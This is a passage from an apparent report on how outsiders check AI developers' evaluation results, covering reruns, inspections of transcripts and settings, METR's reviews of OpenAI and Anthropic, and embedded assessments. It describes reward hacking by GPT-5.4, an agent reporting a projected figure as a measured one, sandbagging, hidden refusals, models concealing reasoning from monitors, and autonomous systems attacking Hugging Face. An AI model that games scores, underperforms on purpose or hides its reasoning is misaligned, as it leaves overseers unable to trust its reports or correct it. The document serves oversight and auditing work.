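Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50. Comparing a model's score on those 50 with its score on the rest would be a natural but weak check on whether this access affected the results. If a model solved 25% of the other problems, its score on the 50 would have to fall below about 12% before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference.

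Anyone repeating the o3 test today would also have to choose between two versions of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, after Epoch found errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Only the old version allows a direct comparison with the published score.

### Matches, and misses without an explanation

Agreement may be more common than the o3 case suggests. Epoch AI compared published scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch got 84.5%. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the eight gaps was statistically significant.

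A published score could have been 4 to 6 points too high, depending on the model, and still have passed Epoch's test, so this confirmation is weaker than it sounds. Seven of the eight scores came from the developers. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch's, and the average gap across all seven was 1.1 points. By chance alone, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so developers' scores may run slightly high. Prompts better suited to the model could explain this without any dishonesty.

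Choosing one model per developer also left out a score that clearly failed to reproduce. Anthropic reported 65% for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch AI suspected that the settings differed but couldn't identify the cause, because evaluators often don't report their prompt or temperature. When it later varied both for one of OpenAI's open-weight models, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread small enough to be due to chance. Prompts mattered more for older models, so a difference in prompts remains a plausible explanation for the 10-point gap.

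An open-weight model's score can depend more on the company hosting it than on the prompt, so a low score may reflect a problem with the host. Epoch tried several hosts and found that some cut answers short or returned nothing. On one route, the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, so it performed equally well at "low" and "high".

Sometimes the outsider's own harness is too weak. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch upgraded its harness, environments and token limits for that coding test in February 2026, and that scores rose significantly when it re-evaluated key models. Anyone who had used the older results to question a developer's score would have relied partly on Epoch's weaker setup. Epoch also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. This matters much less, since it would change one model's leaderboard score from 59.9%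 to 59.8% and could not move any score by more than 3.2 points.

### A reproduction that required detective work

OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists it at 26%. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports a likely reason from the leaderboard's logs. The model had called a file-editing tool 860 times, although the harness didn't include it. OpenAI had apparently trained the model to use that tool and others, but had not published a list of them.

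Mavrin recovered the list of tools from the model's outputs. When prompts defined no tools, the model still generated calls to some, and Mavrin recorded the tool names and inputs. When asked directly, the model output more than 170 tool names, most of them made up, so Mavrin kept only the tools that the model also called in practice. The new harness offered these tools and used the message format from the model's training.

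The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, then scored 60.4% on the coding test at high reasoning effort and 53.3% at medium effort. OpenAI had reported 60.7% and 53.2%. On a mathematics competition, the model scored 91.7%, compared with OpenAI's 90.4%.

The agreement is impressive, but the evidence has weak points. The interval around the 60.4% runs from 56.2% to 64.8%, so a match within half a point is partly luck. Mavrin knew the target scores while building the harness. At high effort, Mavrin repeated attempts that ran out of context until the model gave a final answer, which would raise the score relative to OpenAI's if OpenAI had not done the same. Mavrin didn't rerun the larger model, so the explanation for its 36-point gap is an inference, though a reasonable one.

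For a safety audit, the failed reproduction is the more worrying part of this case. If the threshold had been 50%, the model would have scored far below it with the leaderboard's harness and well above it with OpenAI's.

### Scores that changed after publication

An outsider can also confirm a number that holds only under favourable conditions. In September 2026, OpenAI published a score of 99.99% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the foundation's own test gave 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. The harness explains the gap, and both figures can be correct.

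Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, the score for the older GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then said it was considering restoring the 5.5% figure, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. The lower score may be fairer for customers comparing products, but the company should not discard the 11.5% when making decisions about dangerous capabilities, since it shows what the model can do with more effort.

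Some of the score changes came from only a few test problems. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, which has 41 private problems, the listed score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% (36 solved) to 78% (32) and then to 83% (34). OpenAI attributed such differences to the exact checkpoint, harness and run, and said it had corrected the post to give its best estimates.

An auditor who wants to confirm a published score needs a dated copy of the claim and the settings behind it, but even these may not be enough. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card didn't state how many items the internal hallucination test contained. Outsiders can't rerun the test without the items.

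### Government institutes testing the same model

Differences between evaluation results are easier to explain when the teams share their code and logs. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B. On a set of school maths problems, the model scored 96.4% in the US test, 94.8% in the UK test and, at first, 89.9% in the Singaporean test. The institutes then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the token limit and to the code that extracted the final answer from the model's text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, within 0.2 percentage points of the US score.

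A gap in scores on a reading-comprehension test came instead from differences in prompting, and no evaluator had made a mistake. The US institute asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, and the model scored 82.7 on a 100-point measure of accuracy. With the basic instructions used by Singapore and the UK, it scored 77.5 and 73.3. Under guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, scoring should now always be the same across evaluators, but prompts may vary if the aim is to find out what a model can do.

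In a larger exercise in 2025, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU ran two unnamed open-weight models on two sets of hacking tasks. The teams agreed on baseline settings, including ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then each varied something different. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, though this may not hold for more capable models or other tests. The models ran into faults in the virtual computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

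The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), shows how much results on individual tasks varied between attempts. On one of the two task sets, ten attempts gave mixed results on 45 of 79 tasks for one model and 39 for the other. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so the next five added little precision.

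The summary and the full report also contradict each other. UK AISI's summary attributes a fall in accuracy at higher temperatures to "Model F" and describes "Model E" as largely unaffected. Seah and colleagues report the reverse in the full report, with Model E's average score falling by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures on one set of tasks. Somebody probably swapped the labels in the summary. An auditor can find this error in a few minutes by comparing the documents, but could spend days looking for the effect in the wrong model after rerunning the test from the summary.

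### METR's second measurement

METR has rerun its own evaluations on a large scale. In January, METR (2026) updated the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, which are given here at 50% reliability. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228, and revised 53 others, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. It also switched from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to UK AISI's Inspect. For some models, METR ran the old tasks on the new software, which helps separate the effects of the two changes. The estimates below are in minutes.

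| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | – | 214 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | – | 101 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | – | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | – | 3.5 (in Vivaria) |

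METR did not report a separate figure for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or either version of GPT-4 on the old tasks in Inspect. It ran the new tasks on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 in Vivaria, before OpenAI retired that model. For o3, switching to Inspect lowered the estimate by 16 minutes and the new tasks raised it by 43, so the net rise of 27 minutes obscures the effect of the software. METR found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better in Vivaria on the old tasks, probably because its harness suited them slightly better. On the new tasks, o3's estimates in Vivaria and Inspect differed by only three minutes. METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to chance.

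METR says the new estimates generally fall within its earlier confidence intervals. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is an exception, because its new estimate is below the 4.0 minutes at which its earlier interval started. Those intervals, like the usual error bars, are too wide for judging a rerun on largely the same tasks.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the rest because some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and others were too far behind the best models to affect the trend.

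Two months later, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had also been present in the January rerun. The formula that converted task results into a time horizon included a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and METR didn't have to rerun any tasks.

### Whether AI agents can do the work

Much of the labour in these cases went into installing software, guessing settings and finding faults, and AI agents can now do a good deal of that. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the papers and released code from 36 machine-learning studies and asked them to reproduce 1,029 reported measurements. The agents succeeded 76.4% of the time on average. Their success rate rose to 92.6% when they instead received a package that an earlier agent had prepared, with repaired code, a working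 environment, launch scripts and a guide.

A result counted as a success only if the number was close enough and an AI auditor found no serious violation in how the agent produced it. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex as the main auditor and Anthropic's Claude as the second. The middle columns show the share of matching numbers that each auditor rejected in one round of tests with the original code.

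| Model doing the work | Success with original code | Rejected by Codex | Rejected by Claude | Success with prepared package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 4.5% | 0% | 94.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 6.1% | 0.5% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 7.8% | 5.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 19.9% | 13.7% | 90.8% |

Across all four models, Codex rejected 9.5% of the matches. In one case, an agent measured 32.5 seconds but reported 206 seconds, a projection for the full dataset. Both numbers fell within the tolerance, so the substitution showed only in the execution records.

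The choice of auditor matters. Claude rejected 69% as many results as Codex when Google's model had done the work, but only 29% as many when Anthropic's models had. The violations may have differed in kind, so this doesn't prove that Claude favours Anthropic's models, but a developer should hesitate to let one model family both rerun and audit its evaluations. Two people checked 818 outcomes and found 39 invalid. Codex had missed 8 of these and Claude had missed 15. Each had also wrongly rejected 4 valid outcomes.

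The success rates apply only to results that people had already reproduced. Wang and colleagues started with 1,463 measurements and kept those for which five human-supervised runs agreed with the published figure. For 12.5% of the measurements, the experiments ran but gave incompatible numbers, and for 17.1%, missing files, faulty code or limited resources prevented reproduction. The tolerance was fairly generous, at about three standard deviations of the five runs on either side of their average. With a stricter tolerance, Gemini's success rate with the original code fell from 67.6% to 47.7%.

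These were ordinary research experiments, and an agent rerunning a hacking evaluation would need access to the checkpoint and much stronger isolation. The agents in the study could also see the published figure they were trying to match. An auditor using agents for a rerun can easily remove the temptation to fit the results to that figure by withholding the recorded score until the agents have submitted their results.

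## Cases in which outsiders inspected the evaluation instead

Some evaluations are too demanding for outsiders to repeat, even with AI agents doing the work. OpenAI ran one before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so testing the released version reveals little about what a malicious user could make it do. OpenAI therefore did such training itself ("malicious fine-tuning") to find out whether the model could reach the company's High threshold in hacking or in biology and chemistry. It asked METR and other outsiders to review the method instead of repeating the experiments.

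### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such large training experiments, so OpenAI thought an outside attempt would probably not reveal the worst case. This is a good reason not to ask outsiders to repeat the training, but a weaker one for not letting them test the result, because OpenAI could have given them access to the fine-tuned model without revealing how it had trained it.

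METR started with an early draft of OpenAI's paper on the method, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another OpenAI model that the company had fine-tuned in the same way. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. None of the initial material came from gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI ran those experiments later, in light of the reviewers' advice. METR could therefore improve the test before it happened, but it relied on the published paper and the company's own account for what OpenAI finally did.

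OpenAI also limited what reviewers could recommend. A proposal had to concern better elicitation or additional evaluations, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A reviewer who thought the test needed a two-month laboratory study could not have recommended one.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table has eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional evaluations, one of three requests for information, and not the single suggestion on safeguards. The difference may come from an urgent request that METR considered only partly addressed and left out of its total. METR was fairly generous about another request, for charts showing how biology and hacking scores rise with more computing power at test time. It counted that request as met although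 OpenAI provided the charts for only one evaluation.

METR's most useful recommendation was to run extra checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test that OpenAI said measured the ability to detect errors. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology evaluations but not on this one, so a model's ProtocolQA score could strongly influence whether OpenAI classed it as High. An earlier version of the test turned out to overestimate performance, and rerunning it unchanged would have reproduced the inflated scores. OpenAI fixed the test and reran all the models.

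METR learned less about the threshold itself. It asked for clear criteria for classing a model as High, such as which expert baselines the model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it uses a holistic process that considers evaluation results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. An auditor in this position would know that the model scored 34% and that the company considers that low enough, but not that the limit is 50% or whether the company set it before seeing the score.

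The published review has a small gap in its discussion of the criteria. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the text. The discussion originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, but OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential. METR says this was the only material edit and that its conclusions stayed the same, but readers can't judge how much the missing comparison mattered.

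Rerunning the test wouldn't necessarily have given METR more freedom to publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has released treat as confidential the outputs of unreleased models and any work an assessor creates by using them. An auditor who reran the 34% test before the model's release would need written approval to publish even the new score.

### Checking the assumptions behind Anthropic's sabotage report

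In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that help cause a later catastrophe. The argument rested partly on capability. Anthropic said Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines that argument. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind its ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. An auditor who inspected the file behind a reported evaluation result would be doing similar work.

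METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions that its assessment would depend on. For each one, Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain its answer. Several would apply to almost any capability evaluation:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability.
- The model had not underperformed deliberately at any point in training, including at earlier checkpoints, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught this.
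- METR's access and information were good enough to get performance comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.
- The model had no known abilities that appeared only with tools, settings or prompts that METR lacked.
- Nothing was known that would make the written reasoning look misleadingly clear or harmless.

These questions are useful because a rerun can't answer most of them. If the company's engineers have a special tool format that doubles the score, an auditor using the ordinary format won't see the higher score, however many times they rerun the evaluation. Only the company knows whether the format exists, so the auditor has to ask. METR was unable to publish the answers.

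The review combines inspection with a good deal of trust:

| Question | What METR had to go on | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was Opus 4 below the autonomy threshold? | Anthropic's internal evidence, and METR's own earlier measurements of Claude models | Inspection, supported by independent tests |
| Did the public version hide anything important? | The report with and without redactions | Direct comparison of the two |
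| Did Anthropic's monitors work? | Evidence that Anthropic supplied on request | Inspection of what the company provided |
| How much more effective computing power went into Opus 4 than into earlier models? | Anthropic's estimates and an account of its method | The company's word, since METR couldn't directly verify the figures |
| Were the ten assumptions true? | Written answers and one employee interview | Mostly the company's word |
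| Had any employee reported a relevant breach of the company's safety policy? | A statement from Anthropic | The company's word |

METR tried to make false answers harder to give. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the completed checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic openly asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time of publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one person is unlikely to know about every assumption on the checklist.

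The checklist uncovered a mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad plan may learn to stop writing it down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may have been honest, but an auditor should still ask for the evidence behind a confident answer, because the person who wrote it may never have looked.

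Inspection was less conclusive about elicitation. METR thought Opus 4 could plausibly do many hour-long software tasks reliably with a very expensive harness, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 samples, and noted that Anthropic had published no results from one. METR considered this a minor issue because the ability to do hour-long software tasks would still fall far short of what serious sabotage requires. If Opus 4 had been closer to that level, someone would have had to build and run such a harness.

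An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After several revisions to both documents, the review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication and made no changes.

### A conclusion that changed when METR saw the private figures

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. A question like this has no single test that an auditor could rerun, so the records are the main evidence.

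METR also used numbers from Anthropic's private report to check one of the company's conclusions. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

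METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR reached this view by reading the company's evidence and argument. Rerunning every benchmark would not have revealed how uncertain the private estimate was.

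Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

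The missing evidence matters because the result depends heavily on the analysis. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. A second auditor with the same files might have chosen a different method, but outsiders cannot try one on the redacted data.

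### Errors that a rerun would repeat

METR corrected GPT-5.4's time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers spotted reward hacking. A rerun with the same scorer would have credited the model for the same shortcuts and probably given about 13 hours again.

But the corrected estimate depends on the reviewers' judgement. If a company's threshold were 8 hours, GPT-5.4 would be below it only because reviewers had disqualified some of its successes. An auditor would then have to read the disqualified attempts and decide whether each was a cheat. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they removed, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions.

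When a score is below the threshold, the auditor should examine the failures even more closely, because some may come from a missing file or an unfair scorer. OpenAI calls tasks with such defects "broken problems" and says they are common enough for evaluators to check for them routinely.

### Errors that appear only when the software runs

Inspectors who only read the code and settings will miss some faults. When Epoch AI's reasoning-effort setting failed to reach a model, an inspector who opened the settings file would have seen the intended value and no sign of a fault. Epoch could see the fault because it ran the model at "low" and "high" effort and got the same performance.

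Other faults depend on the machine. A network scanner may work in the developer's office but fail on the evaluation server because a firewall blocks it. A virtual machine with too little memory may crash only when the model starts three programs at once. A careful reader can find these errors in the transcripts if they were logged. But if the scanner returns an empty result instead of an error, the transcript will show that the model scanned the network, found nothing and gave up, which looks like an ordinary failure.

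The auditor can catch many of these faults without using the model. Most hacking exercises have a known solution. The auditor starts the virtual computer, carries out the solution with the same tools the model had, and submits the flag. If the solution fails or the scorer rejects the flag, the exercise could not have measured the model's ability. Doing this for all 100 exercises could take an engineer a few days, but a script can repeat it afterwards with little effort. This check wouldn't catch a fault in the connection between the model and the harness, so the auditor also needs to run a few attempts with the model itself, or watch the developer's staff do so.

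A harness can also work as designed and still suit a model badly, as the public coding leaderboard's harness did with gpt-oss-120b. The logs recorded the model's calls to a missing tool, so inspection could find the probable cause of the low score, but measuring how much the right tools would raise the score required a new run.

### What to inspect

An auditor with a few days and the 34% file could check six things. The last column gives a quick test for each that doesn't depend on the engineers' explanation.

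| What to inspect | What to look for | A quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Token limit, number of attempts, reasoning effort, safety filters, and any changes during the run | Compare the stated limit with the tokens that the longest attempts used |
| Harness code | Missing tools, lost context, and differences from the best harness the engineers tried | Carry out known solutions with the model's tools |
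| Scorer | Right answers rejected because of their format, and shortcuts that earn credit | Submit several answers already known to be right or wrong |
| Exclusions | Who removed each attempt, when, and under which rule | Recalculate the score with every excluded attempt counted as a success |
| Every run started | Abandoned runs, repeats, and runs under another name | Match the list against the computing cluster's usage records |
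| A random sample of transcripts | Refusals, tool failures, shortcuts and signs of deliberate failure | Draw the sample after receiving the complete log |

Auditors should press hardest for the full list of runs, because if a developer reports only the lowest of ten runs, the log of that run is genuine and contains nothing suspicious. Usage records help because a different team usually keeps them, often for billing, and has no particular interest in the score. If the records show 900 hours of cluster use for the hacking test and the reported run accounts for 90, the auditor should ask what the other 810 hours produced. There may be an innocent explanation, since engineers need many trial runs to get a harness working.

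The auditor can find a problem large enough to change the decision without reading every transcript. For the score to reach 50%, at least 16 of the 66 recorded failures would have to become successes. If refusals or broken tools had spoiled 16 of them, a random sample of 10 failures would include at least one about 95% of the time, and a sample of 20 would do so about 99.9% of the time. Finding one doesn't show that there are 15 more, but it is a reason to read more transcripts.

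These percentages hold only if the reader recognises a spoiled attempt. They also don't cover weak elicitation. A transcript that ends at the token limit may look much the same whether the model was ten minutes from a solution or far from one.

If the model wrote 60,000 tokens in each transcript, even ten transcripts would contain roughly 450,000 words, not counting tool output, so an auditor will probably use an AI system to search for refusals and errors, then read the passages it flags. A person still needs to read some transcripts in full, including a few with no flags, to find out what the search misses.

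### How much weight transcripts can bear

Inspection depends on the records being genuine and reasonably informative. Replay or secure hardware can help establish that they are genuine, but even a genuine transcript may not show why the model did what it did.

A model's written reasoning is the best clue an auditor has to why it failed a task. Suppose the model scans a network, finds an open port and then submits a wrong flag. If it wrote that it had run out of ideas, the failure probably reflects its ability. If it wrote that the task looked dangerous, the attempt is a hidden refusal. If it wrote that a high score might delay its release, the attempt is sandbagging. The commands and the score could be identical in all three cases.

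UK AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A transcript with no sign of sandbagging is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred than it was a year ago. The models still leave a record of their commands, so tool failures and many shortcuts should be as easy to find as before.

In 2025, METR had a related worry about Opus 4, that training could teach a model to recognise a test, or to leave a bad motive out of its reasoning, without the model having to work this out in words. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but replied that noticing a test might be a simple task. It considered the problem unlikely because the model's abilities were so limited, a reason that will not apply to stronger models.

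Before relying on a model's reasoning, an auditor should therefore ask how the developer trained that reasoning. If the developer penalised the model for writing about cheating, finding no such writing in 100 transcripts is weak evidence that the model didn't cheat. The auditor can only learn this from training records, which aren't in the evaluation log and which few outsiders have been allowed to see.

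### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic promised better access in September 2026, after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can talk to the staff responsible and use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including checkpoints, source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems.

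None of the four is mainly there to check a recorded capability score. The first assessments concern safeguards and alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can sample from its checkpoints and read its transcripts and monitoring records. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

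Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the assignment closest to an audit of evaluations. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing how well internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. They will see selected evaluations, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can also run some of their own tests on a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. This mix of reading and testing would suit the 34% file well.

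Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

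Others found the restrictions too tight. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

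The approved list would handicap an auditor. The engineer who knows that a better harness solved 55% of the practice exercises may have moved to another team, and the auditor can't ask to speak to someone they have never heard of. Slack messages might reveal the engineer's name, but they would also contain private and commercially sensitive material unrelated to the test, so searching only the evaluation team's channels seems a fair compromise.

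Apollo's complaint, which became public in early December, was about the scope of the assessment. Apollo had planned to examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control during training, testing and use inside the company, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks were continuing.

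Chen's reply doesn't rule out wider access later. Nightingale argued in a memo that the access on offer was too limited to assess the claims in Apollo's assignment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Without the full agreement, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI narrowed the scope or the two sides had understood it differently from the start.

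Limited access hinders an inspection more than a rerun. An auditor needs only one checkpoint and one harness to complete a rerun and report the score. But an inspector who may examine only one part of one model's training can't establish that the list of runs is complete, or that earlier checkpoints showed no deliberate failure, because the missing evidence could be elsewhere. The contract should name in advance the records to be inspected, and ideally tie them to the claim under review. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building the arrangement around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify.

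Publication terms also limit what the public will learn. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned the 55% harness, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation, a document or a new run before reporting it. The rule has some merit because employees can be mistaken, and it gives auditors a good reason to combine interviews with testing. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

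OpenAI may ask assessors to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but less sense for an understated capability score, because customers and regulators may be relying on the wrong figure in the meantime.

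Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models. If its most serious finding concerns one of them, only OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee will see it. Transluce will, however, publish which access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Readers will therefore know if, for example, it asks for a list of every evaluation run and OpenAI refuses.
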